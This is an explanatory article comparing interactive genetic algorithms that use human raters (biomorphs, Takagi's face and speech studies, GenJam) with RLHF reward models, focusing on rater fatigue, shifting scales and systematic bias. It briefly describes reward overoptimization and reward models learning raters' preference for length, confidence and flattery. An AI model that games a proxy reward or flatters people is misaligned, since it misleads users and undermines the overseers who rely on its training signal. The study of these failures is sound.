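# What interactive genetic algorithms with human raters show about learning rewards from human feedback

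## How each method turns human judgements into a target

An interactive genetic algorithm (IGA) is a search that breeds successive generations of candidates, such as images, tunes or product designs, and uses a person's judgements to decide which ones reproduce. It is the best-known form of interactive evolution, the family of evolutionary methods in which people do the judging. Programmers use IGAs when they cannot write down what they want as a formula, as with the look of a handsome vase, but almost anyone could pick the nicest from a set of twelve.

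Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's comparisons which outputs they prefer. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process today, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

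Both methods use raters' judgements, instead of a written goal, to steer the search or the training. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, listed human fatigue among the field's remaining technical problems, years before anyone applied RLHF to a language model. Whether IGA researchers' trouble with raters is relevant to reward models depends on where each method uses a judgement and how it processes it.

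### Biomorphs and evolved images

Takagi traces the field's research back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who published a small breeding program with his book *The Blind Watchmaker* in 1986. The program drew "biomorphs", branching line figures, from nine numbers that served as genes. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins describes a screen with a parent in the middle and fourteen offspring around it, each with a slightly altered gene. The user clicked on one of the offspring, which then moved to the center and produced fourteen offspring of its own.

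Dawkins wanted to show that many small selections can add up to a complex design without a designer. He expected drawings of trees, but within a day, according to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, he was breeding insects, scorpions and water spiders. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, describes the division of labor that made this possible. The computer generates all the drawings blindly, and the person only chooses which to keep. Over time the drawings come to "reflect the taste of the user".

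The computer artist Karl Sims took the idea much further in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991). The genes of an image are a formula that computes a color for every point on the screen. A mutation might swap one function for another, such as an absolute value for a cosine, or wrap the whole formula inside a new function, so the formulas could grow without a fixed limit. Users working on a supercomputer could breed formulas five or six lines long in minutes, and these produced elaborate textures. They usually gave up trying to understand why a given formula produced a given picture, which they didn't need to know because they only had to look at the pictures.

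Sims also let two parents mate, which Dawkins's biomorphs could not do. With that addition all the parts of an IGA are in place.

### One cycle, with numbers

Suppose a designer wants a vase, and a program describes any vase by six numbers between 0 and 1: height, width of the neck and so on. The program begins by displaying twelve random vases. The designer judges each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score becomes the vase's fitness, meaning the number that decides how likely it is to reproduce. (Many systems use a cruder scale with two levels, picked and not picked.)

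Next the program selects parents, drawing them at random but in proportion to fitness. It then crosses them over. In the version Sims used most, each gene of a child comes from one parent or the other with equal probability. Take these parents:

- A = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3)
- B = (0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9)

One possible child is (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9), which takes its first and fifth genes from A and its second, fourth and sixth from B. Finally, the program mutates the child. Sims gave each gene a 20% chance of moving by a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction, so on average a little over one of a vase's six genes changes. Here, the fourth gene might move from 0.6 to 0.75. Twelve such children make up the next generation, and the designer starts judging again.

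Rating 12 candidates in each of 15 generations takes 180 judgements. At five seconds each, that is 15 minutes of steady looking. If the candidates are 30-second tunes, which have to be heard one at a time, it is an hour and a half of listening. According to Sims, genetic algorithms that compute fitness automatically commonly use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more. Rating 1,000 candidates in each of 15 generations would take 15,000 judgements, so interactive genetic algorithms use small populations and few generations. Sims displayed 20 to 40 candidates, and needed 5 to 20 generations for plant shapes and often 10 to 40 for images. Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations, because people tire.

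With so few judgements, each one has a large effect on the next generation. Suppose the designer's twelve scores are one 5, two 4s, two 3s, four 2s and three 1s, which add up to 30. Twelve children with two parents each give 24 places for a parent. The best vase fills 24 × 5/30 = 4 of them on average, and the chance that it fills none is about 1%. If the designer accidentally gives that vase a 1 instead of a 5, the total falls to 26, the vase fills 0.9 places on average, and the chance that it leaves no offspring rises to 39%. If it leaves none and was the only vase with a particular curve in the neck, the curve is lost unless a mutation happens to recreate it. Where the rater picks just one or two parents, as in Sims's system, a mistake has an even larger effect, because a wrongly chosen second parent supplies about half the genes of every child.

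Dawkins's first version of the program could not save genes, so he lost his insects when he switched the machine off. He knew the starting point and had printed pictures of the insect and all 28 of its ancestors, but he could not simply retrace the route. Kelly blames the size of the space, in which "a tiny, almost undetectable error of choice" leads far from the aim. Dawkins later offered $1,000 to anyone who could find a chalice-shaped biomorph he had once come across. The software engineer Thomas Reed won after about forty hours, but he spent 38 of them editing genes directly and said he could never have found it by breeding.

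That is a harsh test, though, because it requires one exact figure. Most people who use an IGA would accept any of a large number of results. Takagi likewise argued that because a rater cannot tell very similar outputs apart, the goal of the search is an area rather than a single point. He also cited simulations in which fluctuations measured from real raters did the search little harm. The rater in an IGA also sees what a bad choice has led to, because the next twelve vases appear on the screen a moment later.

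### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward learning collects judgements in a similar way but uses them quite differently. The AI system produces two outputs for the same request, and a rater says which is better. The rater's recorded choice is called a preference label. Raters can often also mark how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points in some early work, but Lambert notes that training generally uses only which output was better. Engineers then fit a reward model to the labels and train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

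*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors judged the answers. To save time, they ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these carry less information than 36 independent judgements. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfitted, which means it fitted the quirks of its examples at the expense of new cases. The team fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one ranking as a single training item.

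The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that supposes every item has a hidden strength. If a reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 predicts an even split. For a gap of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the prediction is 1/1.37, or about 73%. The prediction rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' points to predict who wins.

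Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from labels. The computer adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of $-\log P$ over the labels, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the model's reward for A is 2 higher than its reward for B. It then gives A an 88% chance of being chosen, so a new label in favor of A barely changes the gap. A label in favor of B, which had only a 12% chance, pushes the gap about seven times as hard in the other direction. The gap settles at 2 when raters choose A about seven times as often as B.

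The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The InstructGPT team set the zero point by hand, so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. The formula also gives each answer a single score. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap is 0, as it would be if nobody could tell the two apart.

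Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning can start. The system answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm shifts the system toward answers that score higher. Engineers normally subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, so that the quantity the system maximizes is

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the original model}$$

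with $\beta$ setting how short the leash is. Without some such restraint the score can keep rising while the quality it stands for falls, a failure known as overoptimization.

### Who judges, and how often

In a plain IGA, a person judges every generation. The designer in the example sees all 180 vases, and none reproduces without a human score. In RLHF, people judge outputs only occasionally. The InstructGPT team used about 33,000 prompts to collect rankings for the reward model, then another 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning, where the reward model scored the outputs. The raters had mostly compared outputs from the system before reinforcement learning, with some from later versions, so much of what the reward model scored was of a kind they had seldom seen. Teams can collect new labels and refit the reward model, and according to the InstructGPT paper, they can repeat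 this cycle continuously.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they asked people about less than 1% of their system's interactions. Lambert describes a later shift in which AI models supply a growing share of the preference labels because their judgements are far cheaper than people's.

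IGA researchers felt the same pressure early on. Sims ended his 1991 paper by suggesting that someone save people's choices from many evolutions and build a system that could learn from them what makes an image successful and generate other successful images. A learned rater is a model trained on people's judgements and used in their place in an evolutionary search. It is the closest thing in IGA research to a reward model, and an IGA that uses one is no longer plain in the sense above.

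### Two kinds of error

Raters make mistakes under both methods, and how much the mistakes matter depends mainly on whether they cancel out.

Random errors are mistakes in judgement that point in no consistent direction, such as a slipped finger or a coin-toss answer from someone who has stopped paying attention. They tend to average out as judgements accumulate. Suppose attentive raters would prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, but one answer in ten is a coin toss (Christiano and colleagues built the same one-in-ten assumption into their model). The observed preference drops to 84% and the fitted gap to about 1.7, but the reward model still ranks A above B. An IGA with twelve candidates has far fewer judgements to average over, though the rater is present to redirect the search as it runs.

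Systematic errors are mistakes that repeatedly favor the same feature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Raters may also favor length. If they treat the longer of two equally good answers as if its length were worth half a point of reward, the formula predicts that it wins 62% of the time. With 100 comparisons, this could be mistaken for luck, since chance typically moves an even split by about five percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, chance typically moves it by only half a percentage point, so the preference is clear. The additional labels therefore give the reward model stronger evidence for the false conclusion that longer answers are better.

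Length, formatting and flattery are surface features here, meaning properties that win approval without making the output better for its purpose. Lambert lists all three among the known biases of preference data. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery, which reflects a human weakness that labeling instructions tend not to cover.

The cases from both fields involve three problems, which do not divide neatly into random and systematic error. Fatigue seems to cause random error, and Takagi's simulations are reassuring if that is all it causes. But a tired rater may also judge by whatever is quickest to see, which makes the error systematic. Inconsistency over time is harder to classify. Sims observed that some users pursue a goal while others follow whatever looks interesting, and for the second group a change of taste halfway through is not a mistake.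 The search adapts to their new choices. A reward model usually can't, because fitting pools the labels from the first week and the last into one set of scores, as though one person had given them all in one sitting.

How often the judge is consulted matters most for the third problem, drift toward surface features. A designer biased toward tall vases applies that bias 180 times, unevenly, and can notice at generation eight that the vases have become absurd, whereas a reward model that has learned the same bias applies it to every output it scores throughout training.

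## Rater fatigue and shifting scales in Takagi's experiments

IGA researchers worked harder on fatigue than on any other rater problem. In 2001 Takagi called it the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution and wrote that most of the field's research, apart from new applications, tried to reduce it. In their 2018 *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Pei and Takagi still called it the main issue.

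Fatigue can mean that rating is unpleasant, that it takes too long, or that the judgements themselves get worse. These need not occur together, since raters may judge accurately when bored or click through without much thought even when comfortable. Worse judgements matter most to anyone who wants to use the ratings as a target, but they are hard to detect when only the rater knows the right answer. Takagi's group mostly measured unpleasantness, by asking people which version of a program they found easier or less tiring.

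### Why raters stop after ten or twenty generations

Rater fatigue limits the number of generations. The population is also limited to about twenty when the candidates are images, because they have to fit on one screen for the rater to compare them. Sounds and films are harder to compare because the rater has to judge each one against the memory of those before it. Large or detailed pictures cause the same problem, since only a few fit on the screen at once. Takagi also considered it tiring to choose between close scores. On a 100-point scale, a rater may have to decide whether a face deserves 62 or 63, a difference that people can't reliably perceive.

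Takagi's group often used a program that draws faces from 18 numbers, such as the width of the mouth and the angle of the eyebrows. The rater scores twenty faces per generation by how closely they resemble a target. Ohsaki and Takagi (1998), in *Improvement of Presenting Interface by Predicting the Evaluation Order*, reported that people needed about three hours to reach the twentieth generation, which works out to about 27 seconds for each of the 400 faces.

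Ohsaki and Takagi stopped their subjects after five generations to avoid tiring them. The group's other tests with people also ran for three or five generations. This was sensible, but the experiments therefore show little about how well a person judges in the fifteenth generation of a single search.

Takagi did not think every task needed that many, because genetic algorithms make much of their progress early. Still, he thought fatigue was keeping the method out of practical use.

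### Coarser scores and simpler screens

One remedy is to offer raters five or seven levels instead of 100 or 200, but the coarser scale rounds away small differences. If a program reduces a scale of 196 levels to five, faces worth 125 and 150 both get a 4, and the search treats them as equally good.

Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, first tested the effect of rounding ratings in a simulation, with a formula in place of the rater. They compared a practically continuous scale with scales of 3 to 15 levels, using ten random starts for each. The scale made almost no difference over the first twenty generations. According to Takagi's survey, rounding slowed the search significantly only after tens or hundreds of generations, which no human rater would reach.

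They then gave the face program to 18 people. When the faces appeared one at a time, people found it significantly easier to score them on five levels than on 196. Scoring single faces on five levels was not significantly harder than scoring faces displayed together on 196 levels.

A second test, with ten people, compared five-level scoring with a mixed method. Raters first gave rough scores, the program sorted the faces by those scores, and the raters then adjusted the scores on the fine scale. People found this even easier than five-level scoring, although it brought back the fine distinctions that were supposed to be the burden. Perhaps people tire from making such distinctions without similar faces alongside. Both tests measured how easy the scoring felt, but not whether the scores were any better.

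Sound allowed a harder test because candidates can't appear side by side. In *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, Todoroki and Takagi (2000) used a program that searches for filter settings to make distorted speech easier to understand. In each generation, people scored twenty versions of a recorded sentence, each about two seconds long, on a five-level scale.

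The researchers suspected that raters who hear many similar sounds lose their sense of what is good, so one version of the program marked the best candidate from the previous generation and let raters replay it at any time. Fifteen people tried the program with and without this reference. Of the twelve who had a preference, eleven found the version with the reference easier and less tiring. Eleven people also had a view on the results, and nine of them thought this version reached good speech faster. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it reflects the raters' impressions rather than a measurement of the search.

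Another experiment compared a screen of twenty play buttons with a screen that had only one. With one button, the next sound played as soon as the rater had scored the last. Of the ten people whose answers the researchers used, nine found this easier. Nine also found it less tiring, and the tenth had no preference. People also completed five generations significantly faster with the single button. The screen also had buttons for going back to correct a mistake. People hardly used them, but some said they felt safer having them.

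The single button may have worked partly because raters no longer felt obliged to compare the sounds with one another and revise their first scores. Todoroki and Takagi warned that this might make the scores less reliable and the search slower, but they had not yet tested it. An interface that reduces discomfort and saves time may therefore also make the judgements worse.

Their experiment on boredom came closer to measuring this. Eighteen people compared three versions of the program. The first kept the same sentence throughout, the second used a different sentence for each of the twenty candidates, and the third changed the sentence once per generation. People found the third version significantly easier than the other two. Giving every candidate its own sentence made the candidates harder to compare, and people rated the best speech in the final generation significantly lower than when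 the sentence never changed.

### Sorting candidates by predicted score

Ohsaki and Takagi tried to help raters by predicting their scores. If the program uses the predictions to display twenty faces roughly from worst to best, the rater should find it easier to compare neighbors. The program predicted a new face's score from the scores of the previous generation, giving more weight to faces whose 18 numbers were close to its own.

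The measure of success was the correlation between the order of the faces on the screen and the order of the scores they went on to receive. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In simulation, prediction raised the correlation from 0.434 to 0.561, a significant improvement. With 16 people, the correlation was 0.493 without prediction and 0.487 with it. When the same people compared the two displays a few days later, there was no significant difference in how they judged the order of the faces or the ease of scoring them.

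The simulation had favored the method because its artificial rater scored a face by its distance from the target, counting all 18 numbers equally, and the program used the same kind of distance to predict the scores. Many human raters, though, said they gave certain parts of the face more weight, and the researchers noticed that eyebrows and mouths changed the impression much more than noses did. They also suspected that the weights shift during a search. Once most of the faces have similar eyes, a rater who had been looking at the eyes may start looking at the mouth.

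Because the predictions failed, the experiment can't show whether a correct order would have reduced fatigue. Some raters thought a better order would help, others doubted that sorting was enough, and some found it easier to judge a very different face among similar ones than a row of similar faces. Takagi's survey describes a similarly disappointing result for a faster search method. The method worked well on test formulas but was not shown to relieve people significantly in the one task tried, which was also face drawing.

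### Scores that depend on the rest of the generation

One reason the same face can get different scores at different times is that the rater's attention shifts. Another is that raters score each candidate against the others on the screen. A vase that got a 5 in the first generation may get only a 3 in the sixth, when its neighbors are better. Todoroki and Takagi required this kind of relative scoring in most of their experiments, telling people to give the best sound in each generation the highest score and the worst the lowest.

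Shifting the scale helps the search. Suppose that late in a run a designer scores twelve vases on a fixed scale, and they are now so good that eleven get a 4 and one gets a 5. The best vase then fills 24 × 5/49, or about 2.4, of the 24 parent places from the earlier example, hardly more than the two that an average vase fills. If the designer spreads the scores from 1 to 5 again, as in the first generation, the best vase fills four. Pei and Takagi likewise argue that absolute scores would weaken selection pressure.

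The trouble begins when somebody trains a model on scores from several generations. The model receives the same vase once with a 5 and once with a 3, and it receives a mediocre early vase with the same score as an excellent late one. Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, treated these differences as noise and proposed a simple way to reduce it. A few candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, and the rater scores them again. The average change in their scores is an estimate of how far the scale has moved, and the program subtracts it from every score in the new generation:

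$$F_j^{\,i+1} = f_j^{\,i+1} - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(f_k^{\,i+1} - f_k^{\,i}\right)$$

Here $f_j^{\,i+1}$ is the score that the rater gave candidate $j$ in generation $i+1$, $F_j^{\,i+1}$ is the corrected score, and $l$ is the number of candidates carried over. Suppose that vases A, B and C survive from the first generation and that D and E are new:

| Vase | Score in generation 1 | Score in generation 2 | Corrected score in generation 2 |
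|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D | – | 5 | 7 |
| E | – | 2 | 4 |

The three surviving vases lost 2, 1 and 3 points, an average of 2, so the program adds 2 to every score in the second generation. This raises D's score from 5 to 7. Without the correction, D would tie with the 5 that A received earlier, even though the designer rated D two points higher than A when seeing them together.

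The designer first scored B and C equally but now puts B two points ahead, and adding the same number to both scores cannot remove that difference. The correction therefore works for a rater who has become stricter across the board, but not for one who has started to care about something else, as the face raters may have done. Over a longer search, the program also has to add each shift to the ones before it, so an error in one affects every later generation.

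Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Evaluation of User Fatigue Reduction Through IEC Rating-Scale Mapping*, tested the correction in simulations on seven standard mathematical functions. The program rounded each function's values to five levels within each generation, to imitate a person's relative scores. A learned rater then screened 200 candidates and selected the best twenty. The search advanced faster on all seven functions with corrected scores than with uncorrected scores or without a learned rater. In the earlier paper, a learned rater had also done better when it trained only on recent generations. Discarding old scores helped less once the program had corrected the scale, so the scale was probably part of the problem with them.

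The test with people is weaker evidence. Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006), in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, asked five women to search a collection of 1,486 fashion images for pictures that looked "light", "heavy" or "energetic". Each woman used both a plain IGA and a version with a learned rater and corrected scores, and each search ran for five generations. Six other women then counted the satisfactory images in each result, which gave 30 comparisons per word. One system won 22, 25 and 24 of these comparisons, and the other won 6, 3 and 3.

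According to the paper's text, the new version won, but the paper's definitions assign the larger numbers to the plain IGA. Someone probably swapped the labels, since four of the five searchers said they were more satisfied with the new version and less tired by it. Even so, the plain IGA had no learned rater, so the gain could have come from screening 200 candidates, with or without the correction. Testing the correction itself would have required a version with a learned rater and uncorrected scores, which the experiment didn't include. The researchers acknowledged that fatigue is "pretty hard to measure" and relied instead on the quality of the results and a questionnaire.

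### Choosing between two candidates

Comparisons avoid the problem of a moving scale. If a designer becomes two points stricter about every vase, both vases in a pair lose two points and the choice stays the same. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same advantage. However, a change in what the designer looks for can still reverse the choice.

Comparing candidates in pairs also suits sounds and films, because the rater has to remember only one other candidate. But comparing each of 16 candidates with every other takes 120 judgements. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but Takagi pointed out that its results are reliable only for the winner. The second-best candidate may lose to the best in the first round.

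Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, proposed a search that needs one comparison per candidate. To build a challenger for each candidate, the differential evolution program takes the difference between two other candidates, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds it to a third. For example, if a gene's value is 0.9 and 0.5 in the first two and 0.6 in the third, and the weight is 0.5, the new value is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. The program then mixes the new genes with those of the candidate being challenged. The rater chooses between the candidate and the challenger, and the winner takes the candidate's place in the population.

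Takagi and Pallez thought it obvious that comparing pairs would be easier on the rater and did not measure it. They tested only how fast the search advanced, with artificial raters and 16 candidates. On the easiest task, with three genes, differential evolution became significantly better than an ordinary IGA and two kinds of tournament after about ten generations. On tasks with five, seven and ten genes, it took about forty generations, and Takagi estimated that most people would stop long before then. The simulated version also built its challengers around the best candidate in the population. A rater who only compares candidates with their challengers never identifies the best one, so finding it would require extra judgements.

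### How much error the search can absorb

Worse judgements would matter less if an IGA could tolerate a lot of inaccuracy. Takagi cited simulations of this kind as reassuring, and the 1996 face study included one. One person scored sixty faces five times each, and the researchers calculated how much the scores for each face varied. They then added random noise of about that size to the artificial rater's scores. Coarse and fine scales still performed about equally well over twenty generations.

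This result is somewhat reassuring about everyday inconsistency in ratings, but it has limits. The fluctuations came from a single person. The simulation compared one scale with another, so it tested the harm done by the noise only indirectly. The noise was also random in both directions, so it did not represent a rater who grows more careless over the hours or gradually changes standards.

Başkent and Edwards (2007), in *Simulating listener errors in using genetic algorithms for perceptual optimization*, tested how much listener error a genetic algorithm can tolerate. Their artificial listener compared distorted sentences in pairs and chose the less intelligible one with a fixed probability. The search still found good settings when up to about 10% of the choices were wrong, but performance dropped considerably beyond that. Başkent and Edwards also varied how large a difference in intelligibility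 the listener needed to have a preference, and found a similar limit at about ten percentage points.

Their search had only six candidates per generation and compared all 15 possible pairs, so several correct answers usually offset a wrong one. They attributed much of the search's tolerance for wrong answers to this redundancy, and warned that skipping comparisons to save time could let errors carry over into later generations. A design that reduces the rater's work by asking for fewer comparisons may therefore need more accurate answers.

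Real listeners did well with the same algorithm. Başkent, Eiler and Edwards (2007), in *Using Genetic Algorithms with Subjective Input from Human Subjects*, wanted to know whether it could help fit cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, and hearing aids. Their method of distorting speech had 4,845 possible settings, and they knew which was clearest. Nine people with normal hearing each ran the search three times. A run took eight generations on average, or about 120 comparisons in 25 minutes.

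The settings differed slightly from run to run, but people understood speech about equally well with them, and on average almost as well as with the best setting. A few runs ended with poorer speech. The researchers attributed this mainly to the randomness of the algorithm and the rule for stopping it, and less to listeners' mistakes.

Research on interactive evolution rarely includes repeat measurements like this one, which was made under favorable conditions. The listeners were between 19 and 34 years old. They were asked which sentence was easier to understand, which has a right answer, whereas someone breeding vases is asked only for a preference. Başkent and Edwards expected more errors from elderly people and those with hearing loss, who are most likely to need the devices.

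Clinicians can sometimes use a performance test instead of relying on opinion, but vase designers have no such test. *Frequency Fitting Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithm in Cochlear Implant Users* describes a search for implant settings with 27 patients, in which settings were selected by how many words the patient recognized. Only the nine patients who had several settings tied for the best score chose the one they thought sounded best. Average word recognition in noise rose from 4.2 to 6.5.

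The three runs per listener measured whether separate searches produced equally good results, not whether a person's judgement declined during a search. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, suggested tracking the rater's eyes for signs of fatigue. Someone who looks back and forth less often, or spends less time on each generation, may be tired, but the paper acknowledges that they may instead have nearly found what they want. The researchers did not test the idea on tired raters. They had no eye tracker, so they asked people to follow their own gaze with a mouse.

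Wang and Takagi's correction could provide a more direct check, because it has the rater score a few candidates twice. If the two scores differed more as the search went on, even after allowing for the shift in scale, that would suggest the rater was becoming less consistent. Wang and colleagues used the repeated scores to adjust the scale but did not report how much the scores differed.

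## GenJam and the first neural networks trained to replace a rater

John Biles, a trumpet player at the Rochester Institute of Technology, introduced GenJam (short for Genetic Jammer), a program that improvises jazz solos, in 1994. He later performed with it as the Al Biles Virtual Quintet, of which he was the only human member. GenJam's raters had to give their opinions while the music was playing, whereas the people who scored faces and sentences for Takagi's group could take their time over each one.

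Biles called his raters mentors. Listening took them a long time, and by 1996 he and two colleagues had tried to train a neural network to rate in their place, but they reported that it failed. Other researchers tried the same with pictures and simple tunes, with somewhat more success.

### Measures and phrases

GenJam evolves two populations together, one of 64 measures and one of 48 phrases. A measure lasts four beats in most tunes, and a phrase is a list of four measures to play in order. As Biles explains in *Life with GenJam* (1999), a measure has eight slots, each holding a number from 0 to 15. A 0 is a rest, a 15 holds the previous note, and any other number starts a new note. GenJam looks up the pitch in a scale that suits the current chord in the accompaniment. The same measure therefore sounds different over different chords, and it never contains a note that is wrong according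 to music theory.

One phrase that Biles printed as an example had a fitness of 25 and consisted of four measures with fitnesses of 7, 26, −9 and 18, so mentors liked a phrase containing a measure they had on balance disliked. The 48 phrases have 192 places for 64 measures, so a measure appears in three places on average, and its fitness combines opinions about all of them.

GenJam picks the phrases for a solo at random. One chorus, or pass through the tune, is often 32 measures long, which fits eight phrases. Hearing all 48 phrases therefore takes at least six choruses, or nearly five minutes at 160 beats per minute.

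To breed, GenJam draws four individuals at random from a population. The two fittest become parents, and their two children replace the other two, so each generation replaces half the population. One child also mutates in ways Biles borrowed from composers, such as moving the melody up or down or playing it backwards. A soloist was ready to play in public after "a dozen or so generations" (Biles 1997, *GenJam*).

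### Crediting a keystroke to music already played

The mentor types "g" for good, "b" for bad, or nothing. Each "g" adds one point to the fitness of both the current measure and the current phrase, and each "b" subtracts one. By the time the mentor reacts, GenJam may be playing the next measure, so Biles moved the rating window for each measure two beats later. A keystroke on beat three or four counts for the current measure, and one on beat one or two counts for the measure before it.

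The effect is easy to work out if the moments that please or annoy a mentor are spread evenly over the measure:

| Mentor's reaction time | Keystrokes credited to the right measure, no shift | Keystrokes credited to the right measure, two-beat shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 beats | 100% | 50% |
| 1 beat | 75% | 75% |
| 2 beats | 50% | 100% |
| 3 beats | 25% | 75% |
| 4 beats | 0% | 50% |

If a mentor takes two beats to react, the shift assigns every point to the right measure, whereas half would otherwise go to the wrong one. If the mentor reacts a beat faster or slower than that, three quarters of the points still go to the right measure.

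Biles chose the delay by experiment. He hid quotations from well-known tunes among random measures, asked mentors to type "g" when they recognized something, and counted how many keystrokes fell in the right window with different delays and tempos. A delay set in beats worked better than one set in seconds, because mentors reacted faster to faster tunes. Two beats last a second at 120 beats per minute and half a second at 240. But the test measured how quickly people recognize a tune, and deciding whether they like an unfamiliar melody may take longer.

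Opinions about whole phrases took longer, so Biles set the delay for phrases at a full measure. He had first tried to collect separate opinions, with capital letters for phrases and small letters for measures, but mentors couldn't decide quickly enough which they meant, so one keystroke rates both. If a mentor types "g" on the third beat of a new phrase, the point goes to the measure that has just begun and to the phrase that has just ended, even though the measure isn't part of that phrase.

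Some of these mistakes probably average out because GenJam plays the phrases in random order. But the measures within a phrase are always in the same order, so a mentor who is consistently slow will give one measure's points to the next every time the phrase plays. This systematic error comes from the mentor's timing rather than taste.

### How mentors behaved

Biles observed mentors mainly at an annual technology fair, where passersby could train a soloist at his booth. He described his findings as anecdotal, and the people who stopped were those who found the music appealing. Mentors were most at ease if they liked jazz, were musicians or worked with computers. Others seldom tried more than one tune. They didn't know enough about music to form opinions about the solos, and often found it intimidating to have to judge them.

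Even professional music teachers struggled to express opinions during a performance instead of afterwards. Computer specialists tended to assume that the program was more complicated than it looked, and guessed at how it "really" worked. *GenJam Populi* (Biles and Eign, 1995) had reported the same in audiences, and suggested that typing two letters seemed too simple for most people to believe. This guessing matters when learning from the keystrokes, because a mentor who types "b" to trigger an imagined mechanism is no longer simply reporting a dislike.

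Mentors also developed very different habits. Some tapped on every beat and switched between "g" and "b" as their opinion changed. Others tapped once at the start of each measure, once every several measures, or rapidly and out of time with the music. Yet mentors generally told Biles that the system responded to them and that each generation was better than the last. He attributed this to genetic algorithms' ability to tolerate noisy fitness scores. He argued that the scores only had to differ in the right direction, "whether it be by one or by 30 units".

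GenJam selects the two fittest of four individuals as parents, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of 30. Someone who taps rarely leaves many measures tied at zero, which makes the choice of parents more random but doesn't favor worse measures. Tapping habits matter more when several people train the same soloist, as at one fair where a series of passersby bred about 15 generations of a single soloist in a day. A mentor who taps on every beat can give a measure four points in one hearing, and so has more influence than one who taps once.

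The mentors' reports are weaker evidence for robustness than they seem, because the music might have improved without their feedback. One musically capable mentor liked what he heard but doubted that he was responsible for it. Biles also wondered whether the feedback mattered, and he trained soloists without any. Every fitness score stayed at zero and GenJam chose parents at random, so any improvement had to come mainly from its built-in musical knowledge.

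He had tried this once in 1994, and after dozens of generations the soloists had sounded little better than at the start. He had since improved the mutations and the way GenJam creates its first measures. Now the soloists sounded good even without feedback, though they seldom produced the "really nice moments" of a well-trained soloist. If random parents are enough for decent music, a mentor whose keystrokes are nearly random will also hear decent music and may well report that the training worked.

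A last test gives better evidence that the mentors' keystrokes steered the search. Mentors trained several soloists to sound bad, and the soloists got steadily worse even though GenJam's musical knowledge worked against this. This was probably easier than training them to sound good, because there are many more ways to sound bad. The test was also informal, like the earlier ones.

Biles eventually dropped the mentor. *GenJam in Transition* (Biles, 2002) describes a version with no explicit fitness that starts from phrases that already sound good. According to *Evolutionary Music* (Biles, 2004), GenJam takes 16 four-measure phrases from a collection of jazz licks, uses their 64 measures as its measure population, and crosses the 16 phrases to make another 32. Biles concluded that fitness was no longer needed because the starting material was so good.

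### When one theme takes over

Biles pointed out in *GenJam in Perspective* that most interactive genetic algorithms search for a single best individual, but GenJam needs its entire population to make up a soloist. A designer who breeds vases wants the population to converge, since one good vase is enough. If GenJam's population converges on variations of one theme, the solo repeats that theme over and over. In his 2004 tutorial, Biles called this "the lick that ate my solo" and warned that it can make a good individual sound bad.

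This can happen without any mistake by the mentor. Suppose a pleasant measure earns a "g" every time it is played. The phrases that contain it also earn points, so they become parents and pass it on. A measure that began in three of the 48 phrases might spread to 24, and an eight-phrase chorus would then play it four times on average. Each "g" was an honest opinion of what the mentor had just heard. But GenJam scores each measure separately, while the mentor's enjoyment also depends on how often the measure has already been played. The mentor can start typing "b", but by then the search may have discarded most of the alternatives.

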